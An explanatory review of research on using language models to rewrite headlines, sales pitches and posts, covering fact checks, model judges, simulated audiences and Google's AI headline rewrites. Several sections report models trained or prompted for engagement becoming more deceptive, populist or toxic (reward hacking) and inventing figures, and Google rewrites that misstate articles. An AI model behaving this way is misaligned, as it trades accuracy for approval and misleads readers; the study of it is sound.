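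An entailment check is better suited to facts. It uses a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The user enters the source text first and the rewrite second, and the model estimates the probability of each label.

"Council wins vote on school bus budget" should fail because the council has delayed the vote. "School bus chaos as council abandons families" should also fail, since nothing in the source text supports "chaos" or "abandons". Rewrite (a) should mostly pass, though a strict checker might object to "your".

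This check doesn't detect omissions. "School bus budget comes before council" would probably pass, even though it leaves out the news that the council delayed a vote. Swapping the two texts solves this problem for a short source text. The rewrite doesn't support the claim that the council delayed a vote, so the reversed check should flag it. Rewrite (b) should fail the reversed check for the same reason.

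The reversed check doesn't work when the source is a whole article, because no headline contains everything the article does. Someone first has to decide which facts the headline must include, which is an editorial judgment. An entailment check also doesn't detect misplaced emphasis. The headline that Cai and colleagues' system wrote about the Shanghai index would pass, because the article did report the minor fall that the headline led with.

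### Asking a model to judge

A language model can judge a rewrite's emphasis and tone as well as its facts. The user gives it the source text, the rewrite and a list of questions, and it returns a rating for each question. But the wording of a headline can sway the model judging it.

Zhou and Zhang tested this with 30 real events and 30 invented ones. They wrote five headlines for each event: one neutral, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one positive and one in the passive voice. Four Chinese models then rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. The table shows how far the ratings moved from those for the neutral headline, and how much less the severity ratings moved when the models could also read the article.

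| Model | Misleadingness, negative verb | Severity, emotional wording | Severity, positive wording | Reduction in severity shift with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The higher ratings for misleadingness may be accurate, since a needlessly negative verb may make a headline more misleading. On 29 pairs of real headlines, one objective and one manipulative, all four models rated the manipulative ones more misleading on average, by 0.59 to 1.32 points. Twenty human raters also rated the negative versions more misleading than the neutral ones, by 0.76 points, which is well within the models' range.

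The severity ratings are more worrying because the event was the same whatever the headline. The shift is partly excusable when a model has only the headline, because it has to estimate severity from the wording, and emotional wording is often a sign of a serious event. That excuse disappears once the model has the article, but some of the shift remained in every model. If the 54% reduction applies equally to the emotional headlines, MiMo would still have rated those events about 0.35 points more severe.

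When a model judges rewrites, a dramatic headline could make the event seem serious enough to justify the drama. For example, a model shown "School bus chaos as council abandons families" might overrate the severity of the delay and then find the headline proportionate. Giving the model the article should help. It might help more to have the model rate how serious the event was from the article alone, before seeing the headline, though Zhou and Zhang didn't test this.

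The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because the study reports no confidence intervals for them. Several headlines were also changed in more than one way at once, so the study can't separate the effect of emotional words from that of a vague number. But all four models shifted in the same direction, so the problem is probably not limited to one of them.

### Changes that nobody asked for

People also use models to polish or paraphrase text without asking for anything catchier. Comparing these rewrites with their sources shows what models tend to change by default, and so what to look for in a rewritten headline.

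#### Persuasion and tone

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) found in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* that giving Llama 3 a persona substantially changed how persuasive its text sounded, even when it was told only to paraphrase. They started with 2,697 pairs of short texts, each made up of an original, such as a clickbait teaser or a line from a political debate, and a version that a model had made more or less persuasive. Three people compared the texts in each pair and rated how much more persuasive the language of one was. The researchers trained a scoring model on these ratings, then used it to test Llama 3 with different personas. A user who tells a model "You are a tabloid editor" and asks it only to reword a headline may therefore get a more persuasive headline.

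The human raters agreed fairly well, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They were more likely to agree that a model had toned a text down than that it had made one more persuasive. This may be because Pauli and colleagues chose mostly texts that were already persuasive, so there was more to remove than to add. The study measured the style of the language, and a text that sounds persuasive doesn't necessarily persuade anyone.

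Rewriting can also change the mood of a text, though not always in the same direction. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models improve student essays and other short arguments. The English arguments became more negative in tone and the German ones much more positive. Part of this difference may come from the researchers scoring sentiment differently in the two languages.

The results for English are surprising, since earlier research found that models tend to write more positively than people. Huber and Niklaus had been concerned that this tendency might turn an argument against something into an argument for it. Their models were small or are now dated, so the direction of the shift may not hold for current ones. But an editor can't assume that a model will preserve the tone, and can't correct for a known bias in advance.

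The rewritten arguments also scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence, but language models gave those scores. Zhou and Zhang's results are a reason to be careful with a model's ratings of wording.

#### Personal voice

*Voice Under Revision* used more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model rewrote 300 personal stories under three prompts, for 2,700 rewrites in all. When the prompt simply asked for the story to be improved, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and emotion words rose by 14%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

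Changes this small can affect tone. One of the paper's examples is "I can't stop crying" versus "I cannot stop crying". Both state the same fact, but the second sounds as if the speaker had time to choose the words.

Asking the model to preserve the author's voice cut the rise in emotion words by roughly 55%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. A user who wants to keep particular words might do better to list them in the prompt, and can easily check whether the rewrite kept them.

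The paper also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its source text by style alone. It correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The choice of model matters, but even with GPT-5.4, most stories had lost whatever made them recognisable to the program. Columns, charity appeals and posts by individuals have more personal voice to lose than news headlines, and readers may care who is speaking to them.

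#### Variety

Rewrites that each pass all five questions can still make texts more alike as a group. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT's release and had three models polish them. They scored the complexity of the writing before and after, and found that rewriting reduced the variance in scores by 21% to 50% across all their datasets and models.

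Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so these figures make the change look larger than it is. A 50% cut in variance reduces the typical distance from the mean by 29%, and a 21% cut reduces it by 11%. That is still a noticeable narrowing from a single round of polishing.

The evidence from published writing is less clear, especially for news. Sourati and colleagues analysed 379,583 community news articles and found that variety in complexity dropped when ChatGPT came out. But changes in the amount of AI-written news didn't reliably predict later changes in variety, although they did for Reddit stories and research abstracts. Something else may have changed at the news site at about the same time.

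A rater who reads one headline at a time can't detect this problem. An editor would have to look at a week's headlines together, and perhaps at a competitor's too.

### Students who preferred ChatGPT's headlines

In many surveys, researchers skip these questions and ask people which headline they prefer. For *Are ChatGPT-Generated Headlines Better Attention Grabbers than Human-Authored Ones?*, Gherheș, Fărcașiu and Cernicova-Buca (2024) surveyed 624 students in Timișoara, Romania. They took 100 news articles with clickbait headlines and had ChatGPT write two new headlines for each, one clickbait and one informative. They gave ChatGPT each article without its original headline. Each student compared ten sets of three headlines, without knowing that AI had written any of them.

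When the students chose the headline that made them most curious, they picked one of ChatGPT's 70.8% of the time. ChatGPT had written two of the three options, so students choosing at random would have picked its headlines 67% of the time.

The human headlines were also all clickbait, because the researchers chose the articles for that reason. The survey therefore can't show whether ChatGPT writes better informative headlines than journalists do. Of the choices that went to clickbait headlines, 56% were for ChatGPT's versions and 44% for the human ones. Gherheș and colleagues describe the human versions as more sober, so the students may have found the more sensational ones more intriguing.

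A second paper on the survey, *AI vs. Human-Authored Headlines* (2025), reports the answers to other questions about the same headlines.

| Which headline... | ChatGPT clickbait | ChatGPT informative | Human clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes you most curious? | 37.5% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| would make you read the article? | 30.1% | 40.5% | 29.4% |
| best reflects the article? | 20.6% | 50.9% | 28.5% |
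| is clearest? | 22.4% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| is honest? | 19.8% | 51.8% | 28.4% |
| is misleading? | 44.7% | 23.3% | 32.0% |

ChatGPT's clickbait made students the most curious, but it was also the most likely to strike them as misleading. It came a distant second when they chose which article they would read. Which of ChatGPT's two styles does best therefore depends on the question a researcher asks. The students were also only predicting what they would read. More than half said they would lose a lot of trust in a publication that often used clickbait, but a quarter said they chose clickbait over informative headlines often or very often.

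None of these answers measures accuracy. The students were asked which headline best reflected the article "even if you haven't read the article", so they could judge only whether a headline sounded accurate. People may be quite good at spotting exaggeration this way, because they can see "shocking" and exclamation marks in the headline, but a neutrally worded mistake gives them no such clue. "Council wins vote on school bus budget" is clear, neutral and believable, so it would probably do well on every question in the table even if it were wrong.

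Some of ChatGPT's headlines may well have contained mistakes. The second paper compares two headlines about Romania's attempt to join the Schengen area, the European zone without routine border checks. In the informative version, Romania and Bulgaria were both rejected, and the article would explain how the Netherlands and Austria voted. In the clickbait version, Bulgaria itself blocked Romania in a "shocking betrayal". If both headlines belong to the same article, as seems likely, at least one is wrong about who blocked whom. In another pair, the informative version is about a county council president apologising for insulting a police officer, while the clickbait version leaves out the apology and adds a threat. The students could not have known about either problem without reading the articles.

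## Simulated audiences

A simulated audience is a language model used in place of readers to predict what they would choose. In the simplest version, the model gets two headlines in a single prompt and predicts which will get more clicks. In more elaborate versions, copies of the model play different personas or base their predictions on lists of what real people have clicked on.

Developers use simulated audiences because testing on real readers is slow and uses up displays that could have gone to a better headline. A typical Upworthy test used about 16,000 displays, whereas Ye and colleagues spent about $16 prompting models to judge more than 3,000 such tests. Training takes even more feedback than testing, and few companies have anything like Facebook's 7 million pairs of old ads. But simulated readers are of little use if they choose differently from real ones, and a model trained to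 write text they choose may learn to do so by making false claims.

### Asking for a prediction or training on clicks

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared models that were only prompted with models fine-tuned on clicks. They excluded the months of faulty randomisation from the Upworthy archive, trained on tests from before October 2014, and evaluated the models on later ones. From each later test they took the two headlines whose click-through rates differed most clearly, if any pair differed significantly. This gave 2,892 pairs.

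| Method | Picked the winner |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs and their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple formula based on embeddings, fitted to clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

Fine-tuning mattered far more than size. After training on clicks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. Giving Opus extra reasoning and five votes per pair helped little, and it reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs.

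The fine-tuning that produced the 86.5% figure uses one whole test at a time. The prompt lists up to eight headlines for the same article as options A, B, C and so on, and the training adjusts the model until its probability for each letter matches that headline's share of the sum of their click-through rates. If three headlines had rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, the targets would be 25%, 25% and 50%.

Jung and An also tried a method that scores one headline at a time:

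predicted click-through rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + s))

Here s is the headline's score and a is the article's appeal, which is the same for every headline in a test. Separating the two keeps a fascinating story from raising the score of a dull headline. This version got 87.4%, too close to 86.5% to rule out chance.

These accuracies apply to pairs with a clear winner, and a third of the later tests had no such pair. When choosing among all the headlines in a test, the fine-tuned models picked the best one 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of their errors are unavoidable because luck decides many close tests.

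A publisher would also need its own click data, because all the tests came from one site whose readers arrived mostly through social media more than ten years ago, and a model trained on them might not suit another audience. With a quarter of the training tests, about 1,900, accuracy on the pairs fell to 77.8%, which is still better than Opus.

### Where the prompted models go wrong

For a test article about Batman and mental illness, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. Both Opus and the prompted 8B model picked the second. Jung and An chose this example because it shows a wider problem with headlines phrased as questions.

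Headlines with a question mark tended to lose at Upworthy, with a correlation of −0.17 between having one and winning. The prompted 8B model slightly favored them, with a correlation of 0.08. Opus disfavored them, but less than half as strongly as readers did (−0.07). After fine-tuning, the 8B model's correlation was −0.17, almost exactly the same as readers'. A developer who used the 8B model without fine-tuning to choose between rewrites would therefore end up with more questions and probably fewer clicks.

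The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Prompts for simulated audiences often tell the model to imagine being a reader and say what it would click. Jung and An found that three models did better when asked instead which headline had got the higher click-through rate. The advantage was 2.5 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.3 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Headline order also affected the answers. Sonnet picked the same headline in both orders only about 72% of the time, so a developer should ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

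Jung and An didn't ask any people what they like, so the study can't establish that the models repeat people's stated preferences while clicks show their real ones. Opus may also have had an unfair advantage. Its prompt named Upworthy and the years of the tests, and the researchers did not check whether it had seen the archive in training. They did check the 8B model, which could complete almost none of the headlines from memory.

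### Clicks, likes and watch time

Jung and An repeated the comparison on records from a news site and two video platforms, fine-tuning a separate copy of the 8B model for each kind of behaviour.

| What the models had to predict | Guessing | Sonnet, asked | 8B model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which news article a reader clicked | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, given the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
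| Whether a video got many or few likes per view, from its title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| The same, with a description of the video's frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| Which of two videos a viewer watched for longer, from the captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, given the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

For news, information about the reader helped much more than fine-tuning did. On 3,000 further lists of articles, Sonnet and the fine-tuned model both scored about 38%. Simulating particular people with known histories may therefore work better than simulating imaginary readers. But these readers were choosing between different stories, which is easier to predict from past clicks than a choice between two wordings of the same story.

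The fine-tuned model also led in predicting likes, but video length may explain most of its lead when it had only titles and categories, because a simple formula that used only length was right 68.6% of the time. Adding frame descriptions improved the fine-tuned model's predictions but barely helped Sonnet. No method predicted watch time well. A simulated audience that predicts one outcome tolerably can therefore be nearly useless for another.

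### Combining predictions with live tests

Ye and colleagues came to similar conclusions with older models. GPT-4 chose the best headline in an Upworthy test 38% to 40% of the time, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so 46.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Giving GPT-4 examples that deliberately labeled the wrong headline as the winner lowered its accuracy by only about a percentage point, so it was probably learning the format of the task from the examples and little about readers. People did no better than chance when a survey asked them to pick the catchier of two headlines.

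Since even the best predictor was wrong more than half the time, Ye and colleagues used its predictions as a starting point for live testing. Their system, LOLA, builds on a kind of test called a bandit, which, unlike an ordinary A/B test, shifts readers towards the better headlines while it is running. A standard bandit gives each headline a score and shows the next reader the one with the highest:

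score = c/n + α√(log t / n)

Here c is the number of clicks on the headline, n is the number of times it has been displayed, t is the number of displays in the whole test so far, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for headlines that few people have seen, so the system keeps showing them.

At the start, the bandit has no clicks to go on and wastes displays on weak headlines. LOLA fills the gap by treating the model's prediction as if it came from earlier readers. If p is the predicted click-through rate and m is the number of imaginary displays, a second score is:

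score = (c + p·m) / (n + m) + α√(log t / (n + m))

Suppose the model predicts 2% and m is 1,000, so the headline starts with 20 imaginary clicks in 1,000 imaginary displays. If it gets 5 real clicks from its first 500 displays, the first term is 25/1,500, or 1.7%. By 9,000 displays the prediction has less influence, so if the headline has 90 real clicks, the term is 110/10,000, or 1.1%, close to the real rate of 1%.

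LOLA calculates both scores for each headline, keeps the lower, and shows the headline whose lower score is highest. This limits the damage when the model overrates a bad headline, because the score based only on real clicks soon drops.

Ye and colleagues simulated LOLA on archived Upworthy results. In short tests, it got 8% to 9% more clicks than an A/B test and 6% to 7% more than a standard bandit, though using the predictions alone did about as well. In longer tests, LOLA beat both the A/B test and the predictions by 4% to 5%, and the bandit by 2% to 3%. A live site with changing readers might not see the same gains. Still, the design is sensible for automatic rewriting, where a model may produce more headlines than a site has readers to test.

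### Correcting a simulated test

A company may want to know how much a change in wording will affect clicks, which is harder to predict than which version will get more of them. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tested this kind of prediction on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click-through rate ten times and averaged the predictions.

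They then tried to correct the predictions using real clicks. If headlines with a predicted click rate of 1.5% actually average 1.2%, a correction can learn to replace 1.5% with 1.2%. The simplest correction fits a straight line, while more flexible ones can fit curves and account for combinations of factors such as headline length.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on clicks per 10,000 displays |
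|---|---|
| Real readers | −11.6 |
| Model, uncorrected | −4.5 |
| Straight-line correction | −5.6 |
| Flexible correction (random forest) | −7.9 |
| Flexible correction (boosted trees) | −7.2 |

The uncorrected predictions had the right direction but were only 39% as large as the real effect. After flexible correction, the estimates are still about a third too small. Persson and colleagues conclude that the correction closes the gap, in the sense that the remaining difference could be due to chance, but 417 tests are too few to tell whether it is.

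By contrast, simulated readers overstated the effects of rewriting headlines in a 2026 experiment by Feroz and Kunst, according to Jung and An. They also cite two 2026 papers, by Hut and Masoero and by Benomar and colleagues, in which simulated tests matched the direction of the effect in past A/B tests 70% to 80% of the time. No general rule, such as "double the effect", can fix errors like these, so each correction needs its own human data.

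Persson and colleagues show that a correction works under two conditions. The model's answers must reflect everything about the change in wording that affects real readers, and the relationship between its answers and real clicks must be the same in the new test as in the old ones. A site that has tested hundreds of questions can check both conditions reasonably well for the next question, but it can't use its old tests to check them for a new kind of headline, such as one with a local joke. A simulation would save the most effort in that case, because the site has no results of its own to go by. The researchers recommend at least a small pilot with people when a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

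### Training a model to win votes

A simulated audience can also supply the feedback for training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model trained this way becomes less honest. They gave it three tasks:

- **Sales:** write a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description.
- **Elections:** write a short campaign speech from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress.
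- **Social media:** write a post from a news article that will get as many likes as possible.

In the prompts for all three tasks, El and Zou told the model to stay faithful to the source text. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 source texts per task and tested them on another 1,024.

The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 personas from a collection of character profiles. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two versions of a text, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. These personas are a strange choice of audience, and there is little reason to think personas make a simulation more accurate. In Maiorano's Upworthy study, which Jung and An cite, a panel of ten personas ranked headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader did.

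El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two versions of a text along with its reasoning, the personas vote, and the model trains to imitate the winner. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each persona wrote about the two versions. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is:

loss = −log P(winning version) − λ · Σ log P(persona's thoughts)

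The sum runs over the 20 personas. Setting λ to 0 gives rejection fine-tuning, and the researchers set it to 1 for text feedback. Text feedback is meant to help because a comment can identify which part of a pitch worked, while a vote carries very little information. Neither term compares the text with its source, so only the instruction in the prompt protects fidelity.

Training usually won votes. The table gives the trained models' share of votes against their untrained selves, where 50% would be a tie.

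| Task | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

### What happened to honesty

To look for harmful changes, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether a sales pitch was deceptive or a speech used charged populist language. For "disinformation", the question was whether the text contained any number that was not in the source. People who checked 20 answers for each question mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but found that it had missed some encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

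The next table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback, in that order.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.4 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 → 2.6 |
| Populist speeches | 26.7 → 30.0 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 24.5 → 25.0 |
| Speeches with new numbers | 5.7 → 7.0 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 → 6.4 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 → 1.7 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.2 → 1.4 |
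| Posts with new numbers | 1.7 → 4.0 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 → 5.5 |

Most of the rates rose, but many of the increases are tiny. With text feedback, the number of deceptive pitches from Llama rose by 14%, from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract sets this 14% beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which deception rose by 5.7%. Its election figures also combine one model's votes with the other model's problems.

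The most striking number in the paper is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media for Qwen trained with text feedback. Its rate rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is too large an increase to be chance. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that the bomb had killed 80. But Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. El and Zou report an average increase of 71% across both models and methods, which is high because Qwen started from a low rate. If the two models' posts are pooled, the share with new numbers rose only from 4.7% to about 5.2%.

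The mixed result suggests that training for approval doesn't make every model more likely to invent things. With text feedback, both models ended near 5%, though one started far below that and the other well above it. Perhaps the personas liked specific figures but couldn't tell true ones from false ones, so Qwen learned to use more figures and got some wrong, while Llama found other ways to win votes. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how many figures the posts contained.

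The test for new numbers is also a crude measure of truth. It would flag a correct total that the model calculated from figures in the article, and would miss "School bus chaos as council abandons families" because it contains no numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated voters and customers described only by age, sex, education level, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. On average, training gained slightly more votes than in the original experiment, but most of the harmful changes were smaller.

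| Average change in flagged texts | Character profiles | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist speeches | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Speeches with new numbers | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Posts with new numbers | +71.1% | +9.2% |

The most consistent finding is that populism rose for both models, both methods and both audiences. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained ones wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A populist speech can accurately describe what a candidate believes, so this is a change in tone more than in accuracy.

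The study has no comparison with models trained on randomly chosen texts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing. This uncertainty matters most for the small increases.

### Did real people agree?

El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Llama wrote one pitch in each pair before training and the other after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Simulated customers preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9%.

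The agreement is encouraging for simulation, but it covers only one model and one task, selling electronics. The 925 choices came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so they are less informative than 925 independent choices. Participants also only said what would make them buy, and spent no money. Simulated audiences may be better at predicting what people say than what they click, and the prompted models in Jung and An did much worse at predicting clicks. Participants saw the pitches without the original product descriptions, so they could not penalise invented features. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the description did not mention the material.

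The trained model's share of votes in the simulation rose by about six points, while the proportion of pitches flagged as deceptive rose by 0.3 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than false claims, such as clearer or livelier writing, though some of it may have come from vague puffery like "high-quality materials". A company willing to pay for the checking could probably discard the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the benefit.

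Outside controls cover only some of this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job on election speeches as unsafe but allowed the ones on sales and social media. But El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on the same election task on their university's computers, where no provider could stop them.

### Revising tweets for engagement

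A model can drift in this way without any training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model revise tweets repeatedly to make them more engaging, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. The tweets became more engaging over the rounds, but also more toxic.

Small changes can add up, as in the loop of rewriting and scoring headlines described earlier, because a slightly harsher tweet that does well becomes the starting point for the next one. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because it happens through the prompt alone. It may be harder to notice than a bad training run, since a developer who tests the model on a single tweet would see nothing wrong.

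El and Zou applied the pressure to appeal to an audience through training rather than prompting, so a bias towards populism affects every draft, including the first. Work on news articles suggests that asking a model just once to make a text more engaging can be enough to change the text's politics.

### Raising engagement without more polarisation

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive they were. On about 1,000 articles, its ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with people's for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation. Among the original articles, each extra point of engagement went with about one extra point of polarisation, even after the researchers accounted for topic.

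The researchers then had the same model rewrite every article to be more engaging. The median engagement score rose from 8 to 9, and the median polarisation score from 6 to 7. The mean polarisation score rose less, from 5.5 to 5.9. When the researchers asked for less engaging versions, polarisation fell to 3.1. GPT-4o-mini scored its own rewrites and gave nearly every "more engaging" version a 9, so the engagement scores may partly reflect a style that the model tends to score highly.

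To separate the two qualities, Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama model with an extension of direct preference optimisation, the method that filled Upworthy headlines with "shocking". The extension, called multi-objective DPO, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on pairs of original articles and more engaging versions.
2. Train a reward model to recognise which of two versions is less polarising.
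3. Train the first model to prefer engaging versions, but adjust the strength of each preference by the difference in polarisation.

The method aims for a preference of this size between two versions:

preference = w · (advantage in engagement) + (1 − w) · (advantage in low polarisation)

The publisher chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1. Suppose one version is 1 point better on engagement and 2 points worse on polarisation. With w at 0.7, the preference is 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1, so the model learns to favour the more engaging version slightly. With w at 0.5, the preference is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, so it learns to favour the less polarising one. If the two versions are equally polarising, it learns to favour the more engaging one at either setting. The model can therefore learn ways of being engaging that don't increase polarisation.

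Cheng and colleagues report that this model made articles more engaging without significantly increasing polarisation, whereas ordinary DPO increased both. The model mainly avoided provocative language and gave a more balanced perspective, which affected polarisation a lot and engagement less. It also did better than ChatGPT prompted to pursue both goals. Giving more weight to low polarisation still reduced engagement somewhat, so the model only partly resolved the conflict between the two goals.

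This is good evidence that a developer can limit a known side effect by measuring it and including it in the training. But the researchers measured engagement using ratings from models and people, and did not test whether anyone clicked on the articles or read them for longer. The method also protects only the qualities that someone has thought to score. "What the council just did to your child's school bus" has no obvious party politics and would probably rate as engaging, so both terms in the formula could favour it. Cheng and colleagues point out that a publisher could add accuracy as another objective. For the school bus headline, that score would have to detect the false impression created by omitting the delay, which the usual fact checks can miss.

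## AI-written headlines and ads in use

AI-written headlines and ads already reach large audiences outside experiments. Advertisers on Facebook can use Meta's rewriting tool, and some newspapers use models to suggest headlines for editors to choose from. Google's case is the best documented because journalists noticed it was changing their headlines and published the originals beside the rewrites.

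### Google's headlines in Discover

Discover is a personalised feed of articles in the Google app and on the home screens of many Android phones. Publishers depend on it heavily. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37% to about 68%.

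In December 2025, The Verge reported that Google was replacing some publishers' headlines in Discover with AI-written ones. Google called this "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users". The table shows three of the changes, taken from The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* and from 9to5Google. The third is a change to 9to5Google's own headline.

| Source text (shortened) | Google's rewrite | What changed |
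|---|---|---|
| "… looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | The story revealed no price |
| "… RX 9070 XT Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | Sales at one shop became a general victory |
| "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds …" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | A small benefit became a harm |

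The full source texts had 15 to 17 words and each rewrite has four, which leaves little room for a qualification such as "on popular German retailer". In another case, Google wrote "BG3 players exploit children" for a PC Gamer article about an exploit (gaming jargon for a loophole) that let players of *Baldur's Gate 3* build an army of unkillable children.

Google told The Verge that the aim was to help people grasp articles more quickly. That is a different goal from winning clicks, and there is no public evidence that Google trained the system on clicks. The rewrites are mixed evidence. MobileSyrup's *Google Discover experiment replaces news headlines with misleading AI-generated ones* describes some as duller than the originals, which training on clicks doesn't usually produce, and others as pure clickbait, which Google's own rules for Discover forbid. A system that only has to be brief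 could produce both. For example, a model could write "Steam Machine price revealed" for a story that doesn't contain that information simply by cutting too much.

In January 2026, Google said that the headlines were no longer an experiment but a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". That statement doesn't specify what Google measured. Satisfaction is also a poor test of accuracy, because someone who reads an inaccurate headline like "Qi2 slows older Pixels" and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied.

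*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports another mistake, in which Google put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that said the opposite. Google says these lines are titles for "trending topics" rather than new headlines for particular articles. It did add AI previews of trending topics to Discover in October 2025. But as CJR points out, the lines are written like headlines and often link to a single story, so a reader would have trouble telling the difference.

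Nobody outside Google seems to know how often its headline rewrites are wrong. Journalists collected the published examples because they were bad, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. CJR mentions a *New York Times* report that one in ten answers in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, was incorrect, but answering a question is a different task from rewording a headline.

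### The test in Google Search

In March 2026, Google confirmed that it was also testing AI-written headlines in ordinary search results. It replaced The Verge's "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". For a review complaining that a "cheat on everything" AI tool had been no help with cheating, the headline became just "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". According to heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026), this turned a clear criticism into something closer to marketing. The new headline contains no false statement, so a fact check alone would probably not flag it.

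Google has changed titles in search results for years. Search Engine Journal cites one analysis of more than 80,000 page titles in which Google had changed 61%, and a follow-up in which the figure was 76%. The older system picked a title from text already on the page or in links to it, while the new one can write its own. For example, the phrase about marketing teams appeared nowhere in The Verge's article.

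The stated aim also differed from the one for Discover. Google wanted titles that better matched what someone had searched for. It also named "facilitating engagement with web content" as a goal, though that could mean no more than helping people find a page they want. Matching a title to a query resembles the tailoring that Cai and colleagues studied, and it carries the same risk of promoting a minor detail to the headline because one reader asked about it.

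Google told CJR in April that the test was "a small experiment" and that in The Verge's case a language model had generated the headline from text on the article page. It said it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments in future. Publishers had some reason to doubt this, since Google had turned the Discover headlines from a "small" experiment into a permanent feature in about a month. But by early December 2026, Google had apparently not announced a wider launch of the Search test.

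### More AI text in Discover

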